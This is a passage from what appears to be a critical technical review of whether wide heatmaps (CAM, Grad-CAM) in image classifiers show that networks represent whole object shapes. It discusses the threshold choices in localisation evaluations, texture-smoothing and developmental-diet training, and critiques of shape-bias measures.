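The last two columns require both a correct label and a good box, so more accurate classification can raise them even if the maps don't change. On ImageNet, CutMix raised the combined score by 1.0 point and classification accuracy, measured in a separate training run, by 2.3 points. More accurate classification could therefore account for the whole localisation gain on ImageNet.

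### What a network learns when parts go missing

Suppose a dog's face, legs and tail each fall in a different square of the Hide-and-Seek grid. On average, all three are visible in only one of every eight showings of the image, but at least one is visible in seven of every eight. Training therefore favours a network that can recognise the dog from any one of these parts over a network that needs to see all three together.

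On the complete photograph, the network then responds to all these parts at once, which produces a wide map, as in the toy network that added its ear and paw totals. The training also doesn't require a network to use the arrangement of the parts.

A network trained on images with hidden parts could still learn to use the arrangement of parts when it is visible. Any two of the three parts appear together in a quarter of the showings, and Cutout leaves most of the layout intact. DeVries and Taylor write that Cutout forces networks to "take more of the full image context into consideration". That is a reasonable expectation if "context" means more parts of the picture, but error rates and wide maps don't test whether a network uses the relations between those parts.

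The few available tests fit the simpler account. Yun and colleagues blanked out either the centre of ImageNet photographs or everything except the centre. On these images, networks trained with Cutout or CutMix made considerably fewer errors than an ordinarily trained network. We would expect this if the networks could recognise an animal from any of several parts rather than needing to see the whole animal.

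The substitute doesn't have to be part of the object. In one failure that Singh and colleagues report, the map for "fence" spread onto the house behind it. Houses and fences often appear together, so the house was a useful clue to the label when squares hid the fence. In another, the map covered a bird and its reflection in the water. Both maps are wider than the ordinary network's and give worse bounding boxes.

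The three methods still suit the goals they were designed for. Singh and colleagues wanted better bounding boxes, which only require every part of the object to light up. DeVries and Taylor wanted networks that cope with partly hidden objects, such as one that can recognise a dog by its legs when a sofa hides its face. Yun and colleagues wanted both, along with features useful for other tasks. Starting an object detector from a CutMix-trained network raised its score from 75.6 to 76.7, while starting from a Cutout-trained network lowered it to 75.0. The mistake comes later, when someone adopts the field's preference for wide heatmaps and takes width as a sign that the network represents the object as a whole.

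### How the threshold changes coverage

Even the claim that these methods produce better outlines depends on where one draws the line between marked and unmarked cells. Suppose two networks give the following maps for the same dog, already divided by their maximum:

| | Head | Neck | Body | Tail | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second network | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

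Each value in the second row is the square root of the corresponding value in the first, so both maps rank the cells in the same order. At a threshold of 20%, the first map covers the head and neck, which make up half of the dog, and the second covers the whole dog. With its threshold lowered to 5%, the first map also covers the whole dog and none of the grass, so the two maps are equally good at separating dog from background.

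Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found the same pattern in real maps. On a photograph of a duck, ordinary CAM peaks at the face, while Hide-and-Seek and another method, ACoL, spread the heat over the body. But with the best threshold for each method, the boxes are about equally good. A fixed threshold can therefore raise a method's score because its maps are flatter. The original papers also used different thresholds. CAM used 20% of the maximum and CutMix used 15%. Singh and colleagues chose 20% for AlexNet and 30% for GoogLeNet after looking at a few training pictures.

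The flatter map still carries information about where a network's evidence lies. In the example, the head supplies 66% of the map's total in the first network and 43% in the second, so the second network does spread its evidence more evenly. Choe and colleagues' measure deliberately ignores this difference, since only the object's outline is needed to draw a box. Shares of the total compare two networks better than coverage at a single threshold, which turns a gradual difference into "half the dog" against "the whole dog".

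### The gains over CAM disappear

Choe and colleagues also identified a problem with tuning. A method that supposedly learns from labels alone still has settings, such as the size of the hidden squares, and researchers had often chosen them by checking results against true boxes, sometimes those of the test set. Choe and colleagues gave CAM and five later methods the same small set of photographs with boxes (10 per class for ImageNet and about 5 per class for birds). For each method, they tried 30 random settings and used the best threshold. They covered three networks and three collections of photographs. Three of the team had also worked on CutMix, one of the methods they re-tested.

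Averaged over all tests, CAM scored 63.8. Hide-and-Seek scored 0.2 points higher and CutMix 0.1 points higher, while the other three methods scored lower. In individual tests, some gains and losses were much larger. On birds, Hide-and-Seek gained 5.2 points with VGG and 4.9 with ResNet-50 but lost 4.4 with Inception, a successor of GoogLeNet.

Comparing the original CutMix results with the new ones shows where the advantage went. The figures are again for ResNet-50 and require both a correct label and a good box:

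| | Ordinary training | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Yun and colleagues | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| ImageNet, Choe and colleagues | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| Birds, Yun and colleagues | 49.4 | 54.8 |
| Birds, Choe and colleagues | 56.1 | 54.5 |

On birds, CutMix scored almost the same in both studies, while the baseline improved by nearly seven points. Training length and other settings also changed between the studies, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the threshold. The longer journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), averaged scores over three levels of required overlap and used fully trained networks instead of networks from their best point in training. With these changes, no later method beat CAM on average. Hide-and-Seek scored 1.4 points below it and CutMix 0.5 points below.

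For comparison, a simple baseline that drew a blob in the middle of every picture, regardless of what the photograph showed, scored 52.3. A second baseline, a network trained directly on the few boxes that the other methods had used for tuning, scored 75.7, far above any of those methods.

The re-evaluation also shows that a network can outline an object well without recognising it. Localisation often peaked early in training, before the network had learned to classify well. One VGG network, selected for the boxes drawn from its maps, located 71.1% of the birds but identified the species of only 26.8% correctly.

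Choe and colleagues argue that labels alone cannot determine an object's outline. Suppose 60% of the patches that show water come from duck photographs, but only 40% of those that show webbed feet do, because geese and swans have them too. A map that correctly reports how strongly each patch suggests "duck" must then rank the water above the feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. A faithful map can therefore leave out part of the animal. Choe and colleagues suggest changing the data, for instance by adding photographs of water without ducks.

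### Later re-evaluations

Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, consider even this protocol too generous, because someone who has only labels has no boxes for choosing a threshold. When they selected networks by classification accuracy and set the threshold automatically from each map, CAM's score on birds fell from 70.40% to 29.37% and Hide-and-Seek's from 75.49% to 30.11%, which cut Hide-and-Seek's lead from five points to less than one. Rough boxes from other pretrained models recovered most of the lost performance, so the maps did contain usable outlines, but finding them required outside information.

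The choice of threshold is still unsettled. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that, on a radar image, a threshold of 45% of the maximum gave a good box, 30% let in too much background, and higher values cut off part of the target. The best value also varied from image to image. *Region-CAM* (2025) uses a fixed threshold of 35% but also reports an advantage over Grad-CAM at all the other thresholds it tests, which is much stronger evidence than an advantage at one threshold. *CLARiTy* (2025), a system for chest X-rays, cites Choe and colleagues and openly fits its thresholds on annotated boxes, trying 15,390 combinations of settings for each type of finding.

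Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, applied the critique to CAM and Grad-CAM on chest X-rays. The test moves each predicted box to the centre, to a random place or a certain distance away, without changing its size. If the moved box scores as well as the original, the map has added no information about location. CAM and Grad-CAM beat the best of these controls on only two to four of seven findings in one collection and two of eight in another. A fixed box got a perfect score for an enlarged heart, because the heart is always in roughly the same place.

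On these X-rays the maps tend to be too wide. With DenseNet-121, another standard network, the median CAM box covered 5.92 times the area a radiologist had marked, so even a perfectly centred box of that size could not score above 0.17 on overlap. The median Grad-CAM box covered 2.80 times the marked area. DenseNet-121 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so at its last layer the two maps differ only in their negative cells, apart from a constant. If Qiu drew both maps from that layer, the CAM box is about twice as large because of how the software handles those cells, not because the network learned anything different.

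## Wider heatmaps read as an understanding of shape: texture smoothing and a self-supervised detector

In localisation research, a wide heatmap is useful because it can give a better bounding box. Two studies also infer from wider heatmaps that a network has learned about the shape of whole objects. *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (Mishra, Shah and colleagues, 2020) draws this conclusion about a classifier trained partly on smoothed photographs. *A Self-Supervised Approach for Enhanced Feature Representations in Object Detection Tasks* (Vilabella, Pérez-Núñez and Remeseiro, 2026; first published in the proceedings of a 2024 conference) draws a similar one about a detector trained mostly without labels. Both networks also did better on some tests, so the heatmaps aren't the only evidence.

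### Smoothing away the texture

Earlier research had found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on textures such as fur. Mishra and colleagues wanted to weaken the texture in the training photographs while keeping the outlines of objects. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels everywhere, so it softens the outlines too. They chose anisotropic diffusion, a filter that Perona and Malik published in 1990, which smooths less where the contrast is high:

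$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial t} = \nabla \cdot (c \, \nabla I), \qquad c = e^{-(\|\nabla I\|/K)^2}$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of the image, $t$ is how long the filter has run, and $\nabla I$ measures how steeply the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Brightness spreads from lighter to darker pixels as heat spreads through metal, and $c$ sets the speed at each point. Mishra and colleagues set $K$ to 20 and ran the filter for 20 steps. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a difference of 5 between neighbouring pixels, as in soft fur, gives $c = 0.94$, so the filter smooths at nearly full speed. A difference of 60, as between a dark animal and snow, gives a $c$ of about 0.0001, so the filter barely blurs the edge.

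The filter blurs weak contrasts and keeps strong ones, which isn't quite the same as blurring texture and keeping shape. It would keep a zebra's stripes and blur the outline of a white bird against a pale sky.

The team added the filtered images to the original ImageNet photographs, trained a ResNet-50 on both, and then fine-tuned it on the originals alone. They compared it with a ResNet-50 trained only on the originals.

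### The complete bird

The new network's Grad-CAM maps covered a larger area than the ordinary network's and included the outlines of objects. Mishra and colleagues write that this suggests less attention to texture and more to "overall holistic shape". In one photograph of a bird, the ordinary network's map marks only the body, while the new network's map marks the whole bird. The ordinary network mislabelled this photograph, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that such failures might come from not attending to the whole object.

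The main text shows five photographs that the new network labelled correctly and the ordinary network got wrong. That choice favours the conclusion, because a network's heatmap is more likely to look bad when the network gets the label wrong. Mishra and colleagues also don't say whether they drew each map for the correct label or for the network's own answer, so the two networks' maps of a photograph may be for different classes.

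The supplement is more balanced. One figure has fifteen photographs: five that both networks got right, five that only the new network did, and five that only the ordinary network did. Other figures include cases where both were wrong. The new network's maps are more diffuse in all three groups, so the pattern doesn't come only from choosing the ordinary network's failures. But apart from a few randomly selected sketches, the paper doesn't explain how the team chose pictures within each group. The team also judged the width of the maps by eye and reports no measure of coverage.

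The lack of measured coverage matters most for the photographs that the new network got wrong. Its maps are still diffuse there, and Mishra and colleagues explain the errors by saying that the maps fail to capture the whole object. They therefore use wide maps to explain both the network's successes and its failures, and without measured coverage nobody can check whether the maps for the failures capture less of the object.

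None of their tests rearranged an object's parts to see whether the classifier's answer changed. The closest was Jigsaw, a training task in which a network is trained to predict the original arrangement of nine shuffled patches. Adding smoothed images to this training raised mean average precision on Pascal VOC classification from 74.82 to 76.77. But the heatmaps came from different networks, and this score measures how useful the Jigsaw networks' features are for classifying intact photographs.

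### Sketches carry little texture

The best evidence for Mishra and colleagues' conclusion comes from accuracy tests rather than heatmaps. Sketch-ImageNet is a collection of drawings of the ImageNet categories. The drawings have little or no texture, so a network that depends on texture should do badly on them. The ordinary network got 13.00% right. A network trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, an earlier remedy for reliance on texture, got 16.36%, and the smoothing network got 24.49%. In another test, on computer-rendered objects whose textures were entirely different in training and testing, smoothing raised accuracy by 10.41 percentage points. These large gains are good evidence that the smoothing network can manage with less texture.

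When the team used the networks as a starting point for other collections of photographs, the gains were much smaller (in per cent correct):

| Collection | Ordinary network | With smoothed images |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90.88 | 91.67 |
| Birds | 90.30 | 91.42 |
| Dogs | 85.35 | 86.40 |
| Cars | 92.1 | 93.1 |
| Textures | 72.66 | 73.03 |

The last row fits poorly with the idea that the network exchanged texture for shape. The task there is to name the texture, so one might have expected a loss, but there was a tiny gain.

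Object detection scores don't closely follow how well a method preserves outlines either. On Pascal VOC, the score rose from 70.7 with ordinary training to 74.37 with anisotropic diffusion, but Gaussian blur, which damages outlines, reached 73.26. Two methods that keep edges scored lower than blur, with cartoon versions of the photographs at 72.31 and bilateral filtering, a relative of anisotropic diffusion, at 71.34.

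In a later version of the paper, Mishra and colleagues attribute the sketch result and the 10.41-point gain to a variant in which a second network, Pix2Pix, learns to imitate the filter. Mishra (2023) repeats the "holistic shape" reading of the heatmaps for this variant in a doctoral thesis, *Self Supervised Learning on Large Scale Datasets*. The later version of the paper also adds a more direct test, using images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. The network improved by only 1.02% at naming the shape's category in these images, against 11.49 points on sketches. The two results would be consistent if the training taught the network to classify images that lack texture but did little to make it favour shape when both are present.

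Even a large gain on that test would have been ambiguous. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture in such images can raise a network's shape score without changing the shapes.

On their conference poster, Mishra and colleagues present the sketch result as evidence of better shape representations. *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion* (2024), a follow-up by other researchers, describes the work more cautiously as narrowing the gap between photographs and drawings, which is closer to what the test measures.

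### A detector trained mostly without labels

Vilabella and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of labelled photographs that an object detector needs. They trained the main part of a network, its backbone, on photographs from the COCO collection without using any labels. Their method, SimCLR, makes two altered versions of each photograph by cropping, flipping, changing colours, blurring and erasing random areas. It trains the backbone, together with a small extra network, to give the two versions similar lists of numbers, $z_i$ and $z_j$, and to give other photographs different ones. The loss for one pair is

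$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ controls how strict the comparison is, and the sum runs over the batch.

They then froze the backbone and added two linear layers, one for the object's class and one for the four coordinates of its box. Only these layers learned from labelled Pascal VOC photographs, each containing a single object. The baseline had the same design, EfficientNet-B1, but its backbone came from ordinary training on ImageNet with labels. These are some of the results for all 20 classes, in per cent, where a good box is one with an overlap above 0.5:

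| Labelled images per class | Correct label, baseline | Correct label, self-supervised | Good box, baseline | Good box, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.59 | 22.23 | 12.06 | 40.80 |
| 20 | 82.25 | 39.05 | 29.11 | 53.90 |
| 200 | 88.15 | 59.04 | 56.80 | 56.85 |

With few labelled images, the self-supervised backbone gives far better bounding boxes but far worse labels. Vilabella and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for five photographs, which they call representative without saying how they chose them. The baseline's maps fall on fragments of the objects, while the self-supervised network's cover the entire shape. From this they "deduce" that their approach is better suited to tasks that require understanding an entire object, and they say the maps explain the better boxes. They did not measure coverage or test the network on objects with rearranged parts.

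The table gives a reason to doubt the deduction. The baseline's backbone was frozen, so its features were the same with 3 labelled images per class as with 200. Yet its share of good boxes rose from 12.06% to 56.80%, practically level with the self-supervised network, which kept a small lead (30.37% against 28.07%) at a stricter overlap of 0.7. The baseline's features must already have contained enough information about the object's extent, but the linear layer needed more examples to extract it. A fragmentary heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks this information.

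The maps also come from the wrong layer to explain the boxes. Vilabella and colleagues computed them from the class-label score, which one linear layer produces, while a separate layer produces the box coordinates. The wide maps therefore describe classification, the task at which their network did worse.

Each photograph also contains only one object, presumably often a large one near the middle, so a network that always gave the same central box might do fairly well. The paper does not include this comparison as a control, unlike Qiu's study of chest X-rays. Good boxes can also depend on positional information that has little to do with shape. *Self-Supervised Learning of Intertwined Content and Positional Features for Object Detection* treats class and position as separate things that a detector's features have to capture.

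### What else could widen a map

A heatmap may widen because the network has lost evidence. Suppose four cells cover a dog, with a value of 10 at the head and 1 in each of the other three. After division by the maximum, only the head cell passes a 20% threshold. If the network becomes much less sensitive to the head, that cell's value might fall to 3. All four cells now pass and the map covers the whole dog, although no cell's value has risen and the class score has fallen from 13 to 6.

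Mishra and colleagues' results make this unlikely for the smoothing network. On photographs that both networks labelled correctly, it gave the right answer a mean probability of 0.93, against 0.59 for the ordinary network. The explanation is still possible for the self-supervised detector. Vilabella and colleagues don't report its confidence, but it labelled far fewer photographs correctly than the baseline, as we would expect if its evidence for the class were weaker. Neither paper reports how the software rescaled the heatmaps, and rescaling alone can change their width.

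The features may also have become smoother, so that neighbouring cells respond more alike whatever the photograph shows. The smoothing network's maps stayed diffuse when its answers were wrong, as we would expect if the network generally produced wide maps. The later version of the paper also reports that the network relies less on fine detail.

SimCLR could have a similar effect. If one crop shows a dog's head and the other its back, training pushes their features together, which could produce an even heatmap over the dog even if the network has learned nothing about how the head and back are arranged. Mishra's thesis points out that in collections such as COCO, two random crops may not even show the same object. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that random cropping makes networks rely more on texture, perhaps because crops cut up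 the overall outline, while changes to an image's appearance had the opposite effect. SimCLR uses both, so we can't tell from the training method alone whether the detector relies more on texture or shape.

Both studies are best explained by the networks using a larger number of local features. Vilabella and colleagues erased random areas of the training images, much as Cutout does, which favours a network that can recognise an object from any of several parts. Smoothing removes faint texture, so the network has to use other cues, many of them along the object's edges. No result in either paper rules out this explanation, including the gain on sketches. A drawing of a bird still has a beak, a claw and the edge of a wing. A network could recognise each of these separately, name the drawing correctly and produce a heatmap that covers the whole bird, without using how the parts are arranged.

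## A network trained on the visual diet of a growing child

Smoothing the training photographs made Mishra and colleagues' network much better at naming sketches, but hardly more likely to choose shape when shape and texture disagreed. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) got a far larger effect by degrading the training images roughly as an infant's eyes would, then sharpening them on a schedule taken from human development. They drew Grad-CAM maps of the resulting network and ran many behavioural tests, so we can ask what the maps add to the tests. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *A human-inspired pipeline could enhance the training of computer vision models*.

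### From newborn to adult in 300 rounds

A newborn sees blurred, faint and nearly colourless images. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision improve from birth to age 25, fitted smooth curves to them, and used the curves to alter the training images. They call the procedure the developmental visual diet, or DVD. At test time, all networks receive sharp images in full colour.

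For sharpness, the program applies a Gaussian blur whose width in pixels, $\sigma$, depends on the width of the image, $w$, and on visual acuity, $x$:

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100 \, x}$$

Acuity is a fraction such as 20/600, which means a person must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 600 feet. On a 224-pixel image, 20/600 vision gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal 20/20 vision gives a blur of 0.3 pixels. For colour, the program mixes the photograph with a grey copy of itself and reduces the share of grey as the simulated child grows.

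The contrast step is less familiar. A Fourier transform splits the image into waves, from broad ones that carry large light and dark areas to narrow ones that carry fine detail. The program deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold and puts the image back together. In the early years the threshold is

$$T_t = \beta \, P_{\max} (1 - C_t)$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta$ at 0.0001 and no contrast sensitivity at all, every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power disappears. At adult sensitivity nothing does. (At later ages an extra divisor lowers the threshold faster.) Like the filter that Mishra and colleagues used, this discards weak signals and keeps strong ones, but it judges each wave over the whole image and not the contrast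 at each point.

Lu and colleagues mostly used ResNet-50 and trained each network for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images. They tried many settings on a small image collection, found a trade-off between shape preference and accuracy, and picked three variants. DVD-S favours shape, DVD-P favours recognition performance, and DVD-B balances the two. The simulated child ages one month per epoch in DVD-S, two in DVD-B and four in DVD-P, so the simulated development takes all 300 epochs in DVD-S and the first 75 in DVD-P.

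### Aeroplanes with elephant skin

The measure of shape preference comes from a test that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. Its 1,280 images combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. A style-transfer program makes them by repainting one picture with the surface patterns of another. If a network answers "aeroplane", it has followed the shape, and if it answers "elephant", the texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the two:

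$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

The score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Lu and colleagues compute it for each of the 16 categories and report the median. Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90. The figure for children comes from *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, a study of 146 children and 9 adults. That study also found that the ability to recognise distorted images is essentially in place by age five.

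These are the results for ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, and on its smaller version with 280,000:

| Training | Shape bias, small collection | Shape bias, full collection | Accuracy, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.34 | 62.99% |
| DVD-P | 0.73 | 0.70 | 65.03% |
| DVD-B | 0.82 | 0.83 | about 58.7% |
| DVD-S | 0.94 | 0.90 | no figure in the text |

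DVD-P is perhaps the most surprising row because it doubles the shape bias and also slightly raises accuracy. Lu and colleagues also trained eight other architectures on the DVD-B schedule, including vision transformers, which have no convolutional filters in most of their layers, and shape bias rose substantially in every one. They had chosen the three variants partly by their shape bias, which would inflate the scores on the small collection, but they reused the settings elsewhere without further tuning.

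Most of the gain comes from the contrast step. A network trained with that step alone reached a shape bias of 0.73, against 0.85 with all three steps in the same comparison. Blur alone gave 0.41, and blur with colour gave 0.44. Order also matters. When the team showed the network the same mixture of degraded images in random age order, its shape bias was lower for most of training. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a related study, also found that a development-like sequence of images led to more global, shape-based processing.

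### What the heatmaps show

To see how the networks classified the cue-conflict images, Lu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. For a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at this layer is CAM with the negative cells removed. The DVD network "predominantly relied on features from patches distributed over the shape", while the baseline gave more weight to small patches or to patches scattered over the background. Lu and colleagues interpreted the DVD network's strategy as closer to that of human vision.

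The figure shows a single trained instance of DVD-B. Lu and colleagues call Grad-CAM "coarse-grained" and treat it as a complement to their other evidence. They also used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. The resulting images can follow an outline much more closely than Grad-CAM's coarse grid can. Lu and colleagues present further examples from this method as showing the same pattern across the 16 categories.

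Lu and colleagues describe a difference in where the two networks' heat falls, which Grad-CAM was made to show. The width of a heatmap alone doesn't separate these networks, because the baseline's heat is scattered over the whole background, which makes its map very wide.

But on these images, the area a heatmap highlights may follow from the network's answer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. In the picture of the aeroplane, evidence for "elephant" is therefore everywhere, while evidence for "aeroplane" is only where the aeroplane is. Lu and colleagues write that they used the gradients of "a target class", without specifying which. If they drew each map for the network's own answer, the map would highlight the aeroplane for a network that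 answers "aeroplane" and skin anywhere in the picture for one that answers "elephant". Two networks that both only add up local patches would produce the same contrast. Comparing both networks' maps for "aeroplane" would be fairer.

Unlike the answers, the maps show that DVD-B's evidence comes from several places on the shape and not just from one part, such as the tail fin. That counts against reliance on a single part, but a wide map doesn't show whether the network needs the parts together.

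### Shapes hidden in scenes

A better test of shape recognition uses pictures that lack the usual local clues. IllusionBench, a benchmark by Hemmat and colleagues, has 6,874 images, each with one of 16 shapes embedded in one of 11 kinds of scene. For instance, the light and dark areas of a forest might together form a teapot, although the picture contains only trees. Lu and colleagues had each network classify the images using the 1,000 ImageNet classes and counted how often the predicted class matched the hidden shape (shape recall) and how often it matched the scene (scene recall).

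The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.71% of images, DVD-P in 16.43%, and DVD-S, here trained on ImageNet, in 36.21%. Scene recall was around 60% for other networks, 46.32% for DVD-P and 20.07% for DVD-S. From DVD-P to DVD-S, scene recall fell 26 points and shape recall rose 20, so on balance correct shapes replaced most of the lost scene answers.

Lu and colleagues also compare DVD-S with large multimodal models, which scored lower, at 12.47% for Llama-4-Scout, 15.17% for GPT-4o and 21.24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. I put little weight on this comparison.

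The main text describes the models as "explicitly prompted to spot the shape", but according to the methods section, they were only prompted to name one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with no mention of a hidden shape. A model that answered with the scene was following its instructions. All three models are also well behind current ones.

The comparison with a style-trained network, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, is more useful. Such networks are among the most shape-biased by the cue-conflict measure, but this one found only 14.32% of the hidden shapes. Lu and colleagues also took the list of numbers that each network computes just before its final layer and plotted the images so that those with similar lists lie close together. The style-trained network and the baseline grouped the images by scene, while the DVD network grouped them by shape. They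 conclude that a high shape bias doesn't necessarily mean that a network processes shape, and the recall figures support this.

The paper doesn't show Grad-CAM maps for the style-trained network. If its maps had also spread over the shapes in the cue-conflict images, we would know that such maps can't detect the difference that the hidden shapes revealed. The paper does show maps for an adversarially trained network, which was trained on images altered to mislead it. Its heat was less concentrated on the object than DVD-B's, and it also grouped the hidden-shape images by scene. The maps and the groupings therefore agree for three networks, which is modest evidence that the maps pick up a real difference. But the maps add little to the groupings and the recall figures, and the best recall figure belongs to DVD-S, not to the variant in the heatmap figure.

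Hidden shapes come closer to testing arrangement than anything in the smoothing or detector studies, because the network has to combine trees or clouds into something larger. That larger shape could still be only part of an object, though. A cat hidden in a forest has two pointed ears, and a network that responds to a pointed ear at a coarse scale could classify the image as a cat without using the ears' position relative to the body. Training on images without weak detail may only have made the network respond at that scale. Moving the ears to the wrong end of the cat would test whether the network uses their position. The Configural Shape Score makes a similar comparison, using pairs of images made from the same patches in different arrangements, but Lu and colleagues did not use it.

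The remaining tests bear less directly on whether the network uses whole objects or local patches. As Lu and colleagues increasingly blurred pictures of objects and faces, the baseline's accuracy fell sharply, while DVD-B's fell about as gradually as that of 20 human participants. They also tried 16 kinds of damage, including noise, snow and JPEG compression. At high severity, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the baseline under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor. Its success with blur is unsurprising because it was trained on blurred images, but its training images contained no snow or added noise, so the benefit extends beyond the conditions it was trained on. None of this damage moves the parts of an object relative to one another in a controlled way, so a network that recognises coarse parts would benefit just as much as one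 that recognises their layout.

### How shape bias can rise without better shape recognition

Shape bias is easy to misread because it is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers combined. It can rise even if the network recognises no more shapes. Suppose a network gives 17 shape answers and 33 texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, and matches neither cue on the other 50. Its shape bias is 17/50, or 0.34. If further training destroys its ability to recognise textures, leaving 2 texture answers and the same 17 shape answers, its shape bias rises to 17/19, or 0.89. That increase is nearly as large as the gap between the baseline and DVD-S.

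Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give this as one of their main objections to the test. (Pum Jun Kim is not the Kim who studied the rescaling of heatmaps.) In one example, they stored the networks' numbers with less and less precision, down to 2 bits. Accuracy fell, but the preference for shape measured by the cue-conflict test grew. On their own measure, sensitivity to both shape and texture declined.

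Kim and colleagues measure sensitivity to shape and texture separately. They collected 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of them recognisable mainly by shape, such as an hourglass, and half mainly by texture, such as brain coral. For each image, they rank all the network's classes and score the network as one divided by the correct label's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place a half. The average score is the network's sensitivity to that cue. Adversarial training increased shape preference on the cue-conflict images but didn't increase sensitivity to either cue. They validate the benchmark partly by checking that each training method has the effect they expected, which is somewhat circular, but the objection to the ratio doesn't depend on their benchmark.

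The objection applies only partly to the DVD result. Lu and colleagues report that the proportion of shape answers itself rose during training, so the network did not merely forget textures. Hidden-shape recall, which also isn't a ratio of two cues, roughly quadrupled.

Many cue-conflict images are also hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues showed these images to ordinary convolutional networks and allowed any ImageNet class as an answer. On average, the networks named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Restricting the answers to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, partly because a network's second or third choice could become its answer. People also struggled to agree on which texture they were seeing, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for the new images.

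The third problem is that a network may score well on "shape" by recognising pieces of contour while making little use of the overall outline. Kim and colleagues compared how well networks did on each category in cue-conflict images, line drawings of edges and filled silhouettes. Performance on cue-conflict shapes correlated mainly with performance on the line drawings, and not with performance on the silhouettes.

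### Silhouettes and infant vision

Silhouettes remove the texture and everything else inside an object's outline. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) reports on a study of more than 200 models, which had trouble with coarse silhouettes, such as a cat's, that people recognise reliably.

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests another infant-like training scheme, in which networks learn without labels from videos of objects. The videos go from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and their frames stay in natural order so that the network sees an object change gradually, as a baby would. The benchmark covers ten datasets, including silhouettes, cue-conflict images, damaged photographs and tests of depth perception. Silhouettes are a sensible addition to a cue-conflict score, given what Kim and colleagues found about edges, but they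 still don't isolate arrangement, since the outline of a cat contains the outline of an ear.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to forcing a choice between shape and texture. A network may follow texture when the two conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, but still depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs. The test may also have exaggerated the difference between networks and people, because people answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

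Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time and measured how much accuracy survived. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, and a smoothing filter that spares strong edges weakened the texture. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of each one's original accuracy that remained:

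| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. However, their comparison is somewhat uneven. By their own measurements, on nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. The larger loss under shuffling may partly reflect this stronger intervention. They acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them. When they suppressed two features at once, networks did better with only shape left than with only texture, which supports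 their conclusion.

The first column matters most for judging whether whole objects are used. On a 224-pixel photograph, each of the nine pieces is about 75 pixels wide, enough to hold a complete head or wheel. Shuffling them destroys the object's layout, but the basic ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy and people keep nearly all of theirs. Burgert and colleagues had mostly selected photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so these may be unusually easy. Even so, people can clearly name many objects from the pieces alone, and a correct answer on an intact photograph is not evidence that a person or network needed the arrangement.

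## BagNet: a network that can only see small patches

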